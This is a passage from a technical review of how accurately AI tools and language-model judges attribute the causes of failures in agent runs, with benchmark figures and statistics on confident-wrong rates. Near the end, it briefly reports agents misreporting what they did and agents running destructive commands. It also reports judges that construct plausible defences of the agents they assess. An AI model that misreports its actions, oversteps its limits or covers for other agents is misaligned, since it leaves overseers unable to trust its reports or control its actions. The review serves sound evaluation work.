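Vague answers, such as "a policy problem around step 3", can lower a tool's confident-wrong rate because a scorer may accept them as right or excuse them as abstentions. *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of a supercomputing centre, sorts answers into full, partial and no abstention, and exempts only full abstentions from its quality scores. It treats doubtful cases as partial, because exempting an answer with real content could hide a failure. A forensic test can use the same rule and also report the share of answers specific enough to act on.

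The number of answers counted as wrong depends heavily on how specific an answer has to be. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tests language-model agents that look for the root cause of system failures. In runs where one of them, Qwen3.7-Plus, found the right location, it named the right type of failure only 46% to 56% of the time, depending on its tools. A benchmark that scores only the location would count the answers in all of these runs as right.

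The same agent shows why long lists of suspects deserve little credit. It considered the true cause in at least 96% of its runs, but even with its most accurate set of tools it chose a wrong cause in 16.4% of cases. If a benchmark gave credit whenever the true cause was among the suspects, the agent would seem almost perfect. To prevent this, the tester can score only the first suspect or count each wrong suspect as a wrong attribution. The report should also give the average list length.

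### Right answers without evidence

The formulas also count a lucky answer as right, even though the same guess could easily be confidently wrong on the next incident. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) measure lucky answers for agents that look for faults in databases. They plant most of the faults themselves, so they know both the cause and the chain of tables through which the error spread.

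In the main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no program reports an error. The cause is a table of exchange rates that supplies the previous day's rates. The error passes through the payments table and the revenue table to the dashboard. Two agents both name the exchange-rate table as the cause. One inspected the rates and payments and traced the connection to revenue, while the other guessed after reading only the dashboard figure and a log.

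Kwok and colleagues separate the two with evidence recall:

evidence recall = items on the evidence path that the agent inspected / all items on the path

The path in this example has three items: the rates, the payments and the revenue table. The careful agent has a recall of 1 and the other has a recall of 1/3. A right answer with a recall below 0.5 is a "lucky guess", and the unsupported rate is the share of right answers that are lucky guesses.

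Seven commercial models each made 128 attempts, two at each of 64 tasks. On average, a model named the right cause in 48% of its attempts, and 18% of its right answers were unsupported. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 68.8% of its attempts, and both right and supported in 58.6%. If tool A had an unsupported rate of 18%, about 13 of its 70 right answers would have too little evidence behind them.

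All 75 lucky guesses came from cases with an explicit error. The agents had inspected enough evidence for all 105 of their right answers about silent errors, like the one in the dashboard. The difference is probably because error messages often include the name of the faulty object, which an agent can repeat without investigating. When Kwok and colleagues withheld the logs and replaced the precise symptom with a generic one, the agents made fewer lucky guesses but were also less accurate.

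"Lucky" is sometimes too harsh a word, because an agent can reasonably infer that a renamed column is the cause if the message names it. The scoring also allows only one path per case, so an agent that reaches the cause by another valid route can lose credit. Kwok and colleagues found that in 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route to the cause could score below 0.5.

Evidence recall also measures only what the tool opened, which may not be what it relied on. In the refund run, a tool could open the outdated policy page, ignore its contents and still name step 3 because most planted faults are at step 3. A tester can check for this by replacing the outdated page with the current one and leaving the rest of the trace unchanged. If the tool still blames the page, it did not base its answer on the page's contents.

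## How often are current tools wrong?

On the harder public benchmarks, tools still identify the wrong step more often than the right one. The results in this section don't include confidence levels, so they don't show how often tools are confidently wrong. Accuracy sets only an upper limit on this, since a tool that is right in 40% of cases can be confidently wrong in at most 60%.

### Who&When since 2025

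When Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025, the best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. Finding the agent is easier partly because there are few candidates. The benchmark's 126 algorithm-generated runs have at most four agents each, so a random guess is right at least a quarter of the time. *AgenTracer* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also did poorly, with accuracy "generally below 10%".

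In October 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* compared several older methods with a new one called SOAP. The table shows how often each method identified the labelled step when it had no access to the task's correct answer.

| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Read step by step | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
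| ErrorProbe (one part proposes a cause, another checks it) | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP tries to avoid blaming a late symptom, such as a retry or an error message, for trouble that began earlier. SOAP has a small open model read the trace and gives each step i a score S_i, based on how much the model's internal activations differ from those for ordinary steps. It then adds part of the later steps' scores:

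final score of step i = S_i + γB_i

B_i is the average score of the later steps, each weighted by how strongly the model attends to step i while reading that later step. γ (between 0 and 1) sets the size of the correction. In the refund run, the payment at step 8 might have the highest S. If the model's attention links the 250 dollars to the search result, some of that score passes back to step 3.

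The test sets are small because each contains only half the runs in its group, which leaves 29 hand-crafted runs and 63 in the other group. SOAP was right on about 10 of the 29 hand-crafted runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 54%. SOAP learns without step labels, but its settings were chosen on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may do worse on a company's own traces. On Magentic-One runs from another benchmark, TraceElephant, SOAP found 23.2% of the labelled steps, while ErrorProbe with GPT-4o found 28.3%.

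SOAP always picks the step with the highest score and cannot abstain, so whenever it misses the labelled step, it picks a wrong one instead. This happened in 52% of the algorithm-generated runs and 66% of the hand-crafted ones. Its scores are not probabilities, and these results don't show which wrong answers a confidence threshold would have removed. Some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible, since Ma and colleagues found the labels uncertain in about half of the Who&When runs they reviewed.

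### AgentRx on 115 failures

Barke and colleagues published AgentRx with their benchmark in February 2026. The tool generates rules that a run should obey and checks every step against them. Some rules come from the tool descriptions and the company's policy, and others come from the run itself. For example, when an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, AgentRx generated a rule that counted the options in the tool's output again. A language model, GPT-5 by default, then receives the list of violations and picks the critical step.

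The 115 failures come from three very different sources: a simulated shop (τ-bench), a system that investigates outages (Flash) and Magentic-One. Barke and colleagues ran each setting three times. The table shows the share of runs in which the tool named the exact step.

| Source | Runs | Median steps | Plain prompt | Best AgentRx setting for each source | One AgentRx setting for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
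| τ-bench | 29 | 36 | 32.2% | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| Flash | 42 | 3 | 80.9% | 83.3% | 80.1% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 31.8% | 31.8% | 24.2% |
| All, weighted by runs | 115 | – | 49.8% | 56.2% | 50.7% |

The single setting in the last column writes all the rules in one pass, then gives the model both the violations and a checklist of failure types. Over all 115 runs, it is barely better than the plain prompt. The larger gain in the second-to-last column depends on choosing a different setting for each source after seeing the results, which a company with new traces can't do.

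The paper reports headline gains of 23.6 percentage points for finding the step and 22.9 for naming the kind of failure, and Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* repeats these figures. In the results by source, the largest gains over the plain prompt are smaller, at 21.8 and 14.9 points respectively, both on τ-bench.

The violations helped most in the shop, which has a written policy and short traces. On Magentic-One, adding them to the plain prompt lowered step accuracy from 31.8% to 25.0%, probably because rules written in one pass over a long trace are often irrelevant. On the 27 Magentic-One runs with at most 50 steps, writing rules step by step raised accuracy from 42.0% to 46.9%.

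The wording of the prompt also affected the results. On τ-bench, a Who&When judge found 17.2% of the steps when asked for the first unrecoverable failure. The same model found 32.2% with the plain prompt in the table, which describes the annotators' own procedure and categories.

A tool that picks the wrong step can still be useful if that step is close to the right one. In the shop, AgentRx picked a step within five of the labeled step in 84% of runs. On Magentic-One it did so in only 51%, and its answers were about 25 steps away on average, so an engineer who started reading there would probably never reach the cause.

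AgentRx can answer "inconclusive" when asked for the kind of failure, but the accuracy figures count that answer as a miss. The figures also include no confidence scores, so readers cannot work out how often the tool was confident but wrong. They show only that, even with the best settings, the tool named the wrong step in about 50 of the 115 runs.

### BLAME: agents that vote on the culprit

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents that carried out a task decide which of them caused its failure. Each agent reviews its own part of the run, then votes privately for the components it considers faulty. The paper compares this method with a single language model that reads the whole run.

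The BLAME benchmark contains faults planted in two systems. One plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children, and the other has twelve agents that trade on financial markets. A fault can lie in an agent, a piece of hardware or a human's action, so BLAME's labels can record causes that Who&When's cannot. Some of the therapy cases contain several faults at once. The tests used one proprietary and two open-weight models on BLAME and on 121 runs from Who&When.

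Voting beat the single judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The largest lead was 50 percentage points. But a method can beat a poor judge by a wide margin and still often be wrong, so these leads do not measure voting's error rate.

The most useful result for a tester is that reading one another's reports made the agents converge on one culprit, often the wrong one. This happened in a fuller version of the method, in which the agents could also question one another before they voted, but the questions did not fix the problem. The shared summary listed every component that more than one agent had flagged, which may have encouraged the convergence.

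Majority voting helps because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the vote is unanimous but right only 60% of the time. An engineer who treated the share of votes for the winning answer as the tool's confidence would trust the second group more, although it is less accurate.

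Agents may also vote for no component, which could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the agent cannot tell. The comparison doesn't count these two cases separately or give a confidence level for the combined vote, so it doesn't show how often that vote is confident but wrong.

### Judges that settle too early

Most of these traces are short. The algorithm-generated runs in Who&When have a median of 2,400 tokens, and the shop runs from AgentRx have a median of 7,200. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, argue that judges fail differently on long traces, where they find a plausible cause early and don't read the rest of the evidence.

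In Continual Search, the method Raj and colleagues propose, the judge first answers as usual. Over three more turns, it is told to challenge its answer and look for evidence it has not yet examined. The control asks the same judge to reconsider its answer without telling it to look further. Raj and colleagues tested both on three sets of long traces, including their own MegaRCA-Mix, which has 50 failed runs with human-labelled causes and a median length of 286,000 tokens.

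| Test and measure | Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (50 runs), F1 for the kind of cause | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TELBench (33 runs), share with the right passage | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| TRAIL (148 runs), location and category both right | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.152 |
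| | GPT-5.5 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.207 |

The results for Opus 4.8 fit the explanation well. On TRAIL, the amount of evidence it read grew from 20,000 to 24,000 tokens with Continual Search, but only to 21,000 when it reconsidered. The results for GPT-5.5 on MegaRCA-Mix fit less well, because reconsidering helped exactly as much as searching. The samples are also small. On TELBench, the total gain for each judge is two runs out of 33.

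Even the improved judges miss a lot. On TELBench, the better one found the right passage in 8 of 33 runs. A stronger model does not necessarily help. With Continual Search, Claude Sonnet 5 and the higher-tier Claude Fable 5 performed about equally well on TRAIL. Opus 4.8 read only about a quarter as many tokens as a typical TRAIL trace contains.

On the short traces from Who&When and AgentRx, the extra turns often changed the answer to a wrong one. The judge had already read nearly everything, so the instruction to doubt its answer pushed it to change the answer without giving it new evidence. Operators should therefore use Continual Search only on long traces.

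The scores do not separate abstentions from other answers or include confidence levels, so a confident-wrong rate cannot be calculated here either. That rate would be particularly interesting in this case because a judge that settles on an answer early may well be as confident as one that has read the whole trace.

### Calculator errors and the "verified" label

Unlike attribution tools, which look for a cause, detection tools report narrower findings, such as "the agent checked this result", but these can be wrong too. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested their own detectors on runs where they knew exactly what had gone wrong.

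Agents solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result with probability 0.15 on each call. Wrong whole numbers were off by 1 or 2 or had two neighbouring digits swapped, and other wrong numbers were off by 5%. The researchers told the agents to use the calculator but did not warn them that it could be wrong. After a pilot with 30 problems per model, they ran eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 70B, on 500 problems twice each, for up to 1,000 traces per model. They replayed every recorded tool call to confirm that the recorded fault locations were correct.

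One detector labels a run "verified" if the agent repeats an earlier calculation. Another checks whether an error spread by looking for the wrong and right values in later steps. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and reached the right answer. The detectors correctly recorded that the error had not spread and that the agent had not repeated the calculation. But anyone who saw only the missing "verified" label would wrongly conclude that the agent had trusted the tool.

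For Claude Opus 4.8, such silent corrections made up 57% of the faults whose effect the detector could determine. The share was 85% for Mistral Large 3 and 10% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These shares are approximate because the flag for silent corrections missed 29% to 50% of the ones that human annotators found.

One of the authors reviewed 90 of the 180 pilot traces. The review agreed with the automatic labels on whether the answer was right (67 of 67), whether the agent had recovered (19 of 19) and whether the fault mattered (18 of 18). For "verified", it agreed in 67 of 81 traces, or 83%, but Cohen's κ was only 0.29. The reason is that the reviewer found a real check in just 6 of the 81:

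| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: not verified | 2 | 63 |

The detector was wrong in 12 of the 16 traces where it reported a check. This 75% error rate is the study's closest equivalent to the share of confident answers that are wrong, although the detector's label includes neither a cause nor a confidence score. A detector that never reported a check would have agreed with the reviewer in 75 of 81 traces, more often than this one did. The false reports occurred because the detector counted every repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. In the two checks it missed, the agent had explained that a result was wrong but had not recalculated it.

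The perfect scores for the other labels are weaker evidence than they look, because the reviewer chose the traces, could see the automatic labels, and confirmed them all at once in 67 of the 90 traces. The researchers had also improved the detector for spreading errors after first looking at the same traces. Before that, the labels for whether the fault mattered agreed in only 14 of 18.

Two further annotators labelled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any labels. They again agreed poorly with the "verified" detector (κ of 0.28 and −0.18), but they agreed no better with each other (0.29). The detector is therefore only part of the problem, because people also disagree about what counts as checking a result. A benchmark would have to define this before it could fairly score any tool.

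### Labels that don't apply and runs cut short

For each yes-or-no label, Adeniji and colleagues also record the evidence behind it, whether the question applied to the run, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction, which they keep beside the original label.

Sometimes neither the wrong value nor the right one appears again, so nobody can tell from the trace whether the error spread. The detector then records the result as "inconclusive". In the pilot, it did so for 12 of 17 faults with one model and 56 of 155 with another. After the researchers improved the detector, it recorded "inconclusive" for 2 of 17 and 6 of 155 on the same traces. So most of the inconclusive results came from the detector's limits rather than from missing evidence, and readers can see this only because the study counted those results.

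Runs that end early can distort a result just as much. Nemotron 3 Ultra answered correctly in 83.1% of all its traces, but in 95.3% of the traces where it gave an answer. A third of Mistral Large 3's runs ended in a server error, nearly always before the calculator had returned anything. A tool that treated these runs as ordinary failures would look for a mistake that the agent never made.

Comparing traces with and without random faults makes the faults look more harmful than they are, because an agent that struggles makes more calls and so receives more faults. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, accuracy was about 26 points lower in traces with a fault than in traces without one. The researchers corrected for this by comparing runs by whether the first call was faulty, which chance alone decides, and the gap fell to 8.4 points.

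A second test used chemistry questions that required looking up molecular energies. Five models used a wrong looked-up value in 681 of 702 cases and repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups. They also stopped rechecking the calculator, although three of them had rechecked it after 41% to 70% of its errors on arithmetic questions. A model can notice that 2 × 3 is not 5, but it can't recompute a molecular energy. It can't recompute the refund limit either, so a detector that relies on visible signs of doubt would probably find none in the refund run.

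### False blame in a healthy system

*Causely*, a May 2026 study in which the vendor tested its own product, reports a 67% false-alarm rate for two AI assistants. Each assistant answered only three questions about a healthy system and got two wrong, so the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

The study concerns outages in a demonstration web shop made up of 24 small services, not failures of AI agents. It tested four assistants with and without Causely's product, which supplies a map of how the services affect one another. The assistants wrongly reported an incident in 4 of 12 answers without the product and 1 of 12 with it. Codex, running GPT-5.4 mini, and HolmesGPT, running Claude Sonnet, gave the false alarms. Claude Code and a version of HolmesGPT with a Gemini model gave none.

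Two of the three questions were deliberately misleading. Both claimed that the checkout service was producing many errors, and one asked for the root cause. The right answer was that there was no root cause. Codex blamed a restart from 74 minutes earlier. HolmesGPT concluded that the checkout service was not responding, but its own test had failed because a program was missing. In another case it blamed security errors that were real but unrelated to checkout. Each explanation used a real observation, so an engineer would have had to investigate before rejecting it.

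Without the product, the same four assistants got only 3 of 24 answers wrong when the system had a fault. A test limited to real faults would have found a 12.5% error rate and missed the 33% rate on healthy systems. With so few cases, though, the difference could be due to chance.

The vendor wrote the scoring rules before collecting the data, which is good practice, but it also chose the questions, the fault and the comparison. The scoring was pass or fail, with no separate category for abstentions and no measure of confidence, so readers can't tell whether the false alarms were firm or hedged. The study provides useful examples, but its percentages are too unreliable to plan with.

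False blame is not limited to outage tools, as the judges that found errors in successful coding runs showed.

### Blaming the task instead of the agent

A coding agent can fail a benchmark task because it made a mistake or because the task has a defect, such as an ambiguous description, an unreliable test or a broken environment. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) tested whether language-model judges can tell the difference. It compared three models with three levels of access: the text of the trace, read-only access to the files, and a sandbox where the judge could run code and tests.

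The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, agreed with the human labels at a κ of 0.833, while human annotators agreed with one another at 0.929. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports human agreement above 0.84 on 158 annotations from two benchmarks. People seem to agree on this question much more than on the exact step or on what counts as verification, perhaps because they can often settle it by running the test. The sandbox did not help every model equally.

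When the weaker models erred, they tended to blame the task and construct plausible defences of the agent. METR's investigators noticed something similar when their AI analysts adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

An operator who believes such a judge will change a sound test and leave the agent as it is. The bias also harms training, because a developer who removes tasks labelled defective would remove some of the agent's real mistakes. κ does not show this bias because it counts a wrongly blamed task and a wrongly blamed agent as the same disagreement. An evaluation of a judge should report the two mistakes separately, along with abstentions and confidence, because the rate of confident wrong answers cannot be calculated from κ alone.

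### Comparing the results

The figures above measure different things, so a percentage in one row of this table cannot be compared with one in another.

| What the figure measures | Study | Cases | Result | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | Who&When in 2025 | Failed runs in the original benchmark | 14.2% | No separate count |
| Exact step | SOAP | 63 and 29 failed runs | 47.6% and 34.5% | Not possible |
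| Exact step | Barke and colleagues | 115 failed runs | 56.2% with the best settings | Possible only for the kind of failure, and scored as misses |
| Kind of cause (F1) | Raj and colleagues | 50 failed runs | 0.608 at best | No separate count |
| Lead over a single judge | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Nine combinations of model and benchmark | Up to 50 points | Mixed with "no fault" |
| Agreement with people on "verified" | Adeniji and colleagues | 81 traces | κ = 0.29 | Counted, but for a different label |
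| Agreement with people on agent or task | Hu and colleagues | Failed coding runs | κ = 0.833 at best | No separate count |
| False alarms | *Causely* | 12 answers about a healthy system | 4 of 12 | No separate count |

None of the rows includes a confidence level. DoVer's share of inconclusive verdicts is the closest to an abstention rate for root attributions. But DoVer tested whether its repairs worked and did not check the suspected causes against independent labels, so its results don't show how often confident attributions are wrong either.

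The studies show that many mistakes follow a pattern. Tools often choose whatever is easiest to see, such as a noisy late step, an old restart or a repeated calculation. Asking the same kind of judge several times will not remove these mistakes, because each answer is likely to be wrong in the same way.

Correcting one kind of mistake can also make another more common. Continual Search reduces the errors of judges that stop too early, but its benchmarks contain only failed runs, where there is always an error to find. On a successful run, an instruction to keep looking might produce the kind of false blame seen in the healthy web shop. More searching doesn't always do this, since Claude Code used about seven times as many tokens per question on the healthy system as on the faulty one and raised no false alarm. But until someone tests Continual Search on clean controls, an operator should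 use it only on runs already known to have failed.

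## What does a benchmark result say about the next real incident?

A perfect score on a small test is compatible with a fairly high error rate. Suppose a tool gives no confident but wrong answers in 30 independent cases. If its true confident-wrong rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^30. The upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

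For n = 30 this gives 9.5%. If the true error rate were any higher, the tool would make at least one such mistake in more than 95% of tests of 30 cases.

| Independent cases, none confidently wrong | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A company that wants evidence that a tool's error rate is below 1% needs the tool to get 299 cases right with no errors, more than the 115 failures in AgentRx's benchmark or the 200 in AgentErrorBench.

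The textbook interval for a proportion, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is useless when there are no mistakes, because p̂ is then 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks with known accuracy. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which most statistics software can calculate.

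### Near-copies and repeated runs

The 9.5% bound assumes that the 30 cases are independent. They might not be if the tester made them from six templates, with five versions of each that differ only in the customer's name and the amount. If a tool that solves one version always solves the other four, the test has only six independent cases and the bound is 39%. The dependence is usually weaker, so the true bound lies between 9.5% and 39%, but it can't be estimated more precisely from a test in which the tool made no mistakes.

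When there are some mistakes, the tester can measure the dependence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which in a simple form are

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Here s_ic is 1 if the tool was confidently wrong on case i of template c and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average over all n cases. The formula adds up the deviations within each template before squaring them, so mistakes that occur together count for more. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are also unreliable on small tests, so a report should always give the number of templates beside the number of cases.

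Running a tool five times on each of 30 cases produces 150 answers, but the tool has still analysed only 30 failures. Treating the answers as 150 independent cases would lower the bound from 9.5% to 2.0%. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each case and calculating the error from those averages.

Repeated runs reduce the noise that comes from the tool itself. In Miller's worked example, a second run per question reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such tests, the same model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. A single run can therefore easily rank two tools in the wrong order.

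### Rare incidents and false alarms

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of failed and clean runs, but incidents may be rare among a company's actual runs. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs, of which 100 contain an incident. Its tool detects 95% of incidents and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean run | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
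| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or 4.5%, are real. On a benchmark with 100 incidents and 100 clean controls, the same tool would raise 95 true alarms and 2 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be real. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of runs with an incident, then

share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show that a tool has a rate this low, a tester would need to run it on roughly 3,000 clean controls without a false alarm.

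The false alarms do further harm if the company passes every alarm to an attribution tool that cannot abstain, such as SOAP, because the tool would name a faulty step in all 1,998 clean runs that were flagged. Rechecking the alarms with a second detector that has the same error rates would leave about 90 true and 40 false ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, which is unlikely for two language-model judges.

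The 5 missed incidents are also hard to find. If reviewers read 299 randomly chosen runs that raised no alarm and find nothing wrong, they can conclude only that fewer than 1% of such runs contain an incident, which still allows for more than 900 missed incidents.

### From constructed faults to natural ones

All these calculations assume that future incidents resemble the test cases. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens when they don't. Zhu and Pu built 216 traces in which one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, a later tool updates that record without any error, and a final check finds the mismatch. With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each named the step that introduced the fault in 97.2% of cases, and the weakest of five models did so in 33.8%.

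Zhu and Pu then gave the same five models 218 natural failures from the TraceElephant benchmark. The best model found 24.3% of the labelled steps and the worst 9.6%. Zhu and Pu shortened the long inputs in these traces, and the natural labels are less certain, so the drop has several possible causes. Even so, a company that expected 97% accuracy on its own failures would probably get much less.

The mix of faults in a benchmark can also differ from the mix in real incidents. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a method for improving the software around an agent, planted 15 kinds of fault in successful runs. Duplicating a retry loop made 99.2% of the runs fail, while cutting off part of the context made only 0.4% fail. A benchmark that keeps only failed runs will therefore contain many examples of the first fault and hardly any of the second, even if its builders plant both equally often. Two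 faults together made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either did alone, so a test with one fault per run may omit a common way that agents fail.

Real traces can also be far longer than benchmark traces, as they were in the Hugging Face incident. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* warns that language-model judges can be unreliable on long traces.

Finally, agents sometimes misreport what they did, as Gemini 3.5 Flash often did in the ROGUE-AI replications. A benchmark in which every agent message is true can't test whether a tool detects false reports. Testing this requires cases where the agent's account contradicts a record the agent can't edit, such as a payment ledger.

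### What attribution loses when the logs are incomplete

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark for measuring the effect of missing logs. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One, the coding agent SWE-Agent, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task. A program between the agents and their language model recorded every request and response. Three annotators labelled the responsible agent and the step at which failure became inevitable.

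Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record. The judge was a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps and had the correct answer to the original task.

| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs (the text each agent received) | 56% | 19% |
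| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs, a judge can't tell whether an agent ignored information or never received it. In the refund run, the log would still show the 250-dollar limit in the plan at step 6, but not what the agent had read before writing the plan. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because its logs contain only the agents' outputs.

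Even the full-trace figures are probably optimistic for a real incident, where the correct answer is often unknown. The judge found 30% of the steps when it was given the answer and 26% when it was not. Re-running parts of the task, with the answer provided, raised the figure from 30% to 33%, a gain of only about seven runs.

Accuracy also depended on where the failure occurred. In Magentic-One, the judge found 8% of the faults that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last, although most of that system's failures begin early. The ranking of methods changed between benchmarks too. On Who&When, GPT-4o did better when it read the trace step by step, but on TraceElephant it did better when it read the whole trace at once, at 28% compared with 17%.

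GPT-4o is an old model, and three systems cannot represent all agents, but newer models also depend on what the logs contain. When Zhu and Pu reduced their traces to generic fields from two common logging standards, all five models still detected nearly every failure, because the log included the failed final check. The models identified the step that introduced the fault in at most 0.5% of cases, and about 99% of their answers named the visible symptom instead. Companies that want to find causes should record more than these generic fields.

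Zhu and Pu also tested whether the models would abstain. They gave the models pairs of traces that looked identical but had different causes, and told them to answer "insufficient evidence" when they could not identify a unique origin. In the pairs that kept the most detail, Claude Opus 5 still named a cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in 100%. If an unhedged answer counts as confident, these are confident-wrong rates when evidence is insufficient.

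The rates fell to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% for the first three models after all five were told to rule out rival explanations first, but the instruction did not help the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol also abstained more often in cases where it had enough evidence, 34.0% of the time instead of 24.3%.

### Comparing test faults with reported incidents

A tester can look for gaps in a benchmark by comparing the faults it includes with public incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses from 2022 to 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and also lists the kind of system, the trigger and the consequences if the source gives enough detail.

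Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents. InjecAgent covers 3 of the registry's 12 kinds of system, and an attacker's hidden instruction triggers every one of its cases. The registry also contains 92 failures without any attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked for, and InjecAgent cannot show how an agent behaves in those situations. Builders of a forensic benchmark can make the same comparison by listing their planted faults beside the registry's triggers and marking the triggers they left out.

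The registry does not give failure rates, because nobody knows how many runs took place without an incident. Its counts also depend on who publishes. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, but the share varies enormously with how the event became known:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
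| Weakness reported to the vendor or found in a shipped product | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records with real harm would fall even if no agent became safer. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm. Removing the records from a single research website raises that share to 31%.

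The registry also probably omits most small failures, because a shop that overpays a customer by 150 dollars has little reason to announce it. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. A company can still use the registry to find faults that a benchmark lacks, but to decide how many cases of each to include, it needs its own records, including the number of runs.

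### Treating an attribution as a hypothesis

A tool's error rate on real incidents is uncertain, so an investigator should treat its answer as a hypothesis and look for evidence against it. If the outdated policy page caused the bad refund, other refunds that relied on that page should show the same 250-dollar limit, and refunds that used the current page should not. The investigator can check this in existing records before re-running anything.

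Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept two kinds of support for a claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure. One is a re-run of that case with the suspected cause changed. The other is a finding from a tool that has done well on a representative test set whose labels come from such re-runs, with the tool's calibration and uncertainty reported. A benchmark result can therefore support an attribution in a new incident only if the incident resembles the benchmark's cases.

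Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose four grades of evidence, each of which limits what an incident report may claim.

| Grade | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An explanation based on reading the trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed trace, with proof that nobody altered or omitted entries | What the system recorded, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1 plus re-runs with the suspected cause removed, and an interval for the effect | A cause |
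| E3 | E2 plus confirmation from independent records at another organisation | The responsible person or company |

A tool that reads the refund trace and names step 3 provides E0. If the trace is sealed, the report may state that the search returned an outdated page. If replacing the page raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, the report may call the page a cause. Blaming the company that runs the search service also requires independent evidence, such as the company's own log of the pages it returned.

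HANSARD's recorders sit outside the agents and log every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory change and delegated task. They number the entries, so a missing one leaves a visible gap. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour goes into the record, but it cannot support a claim about the cause. If the company has not installed the recorders before an incident, every later finding stays at E0.

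That rule seems too strict for ordinary debugging. An engineer who re-runs the refund agent from unsealed logs and sees a clear improvement has good reason to replace the page. The rule makes much more sense when a report could get somebody fired or lead to a lawsuit.

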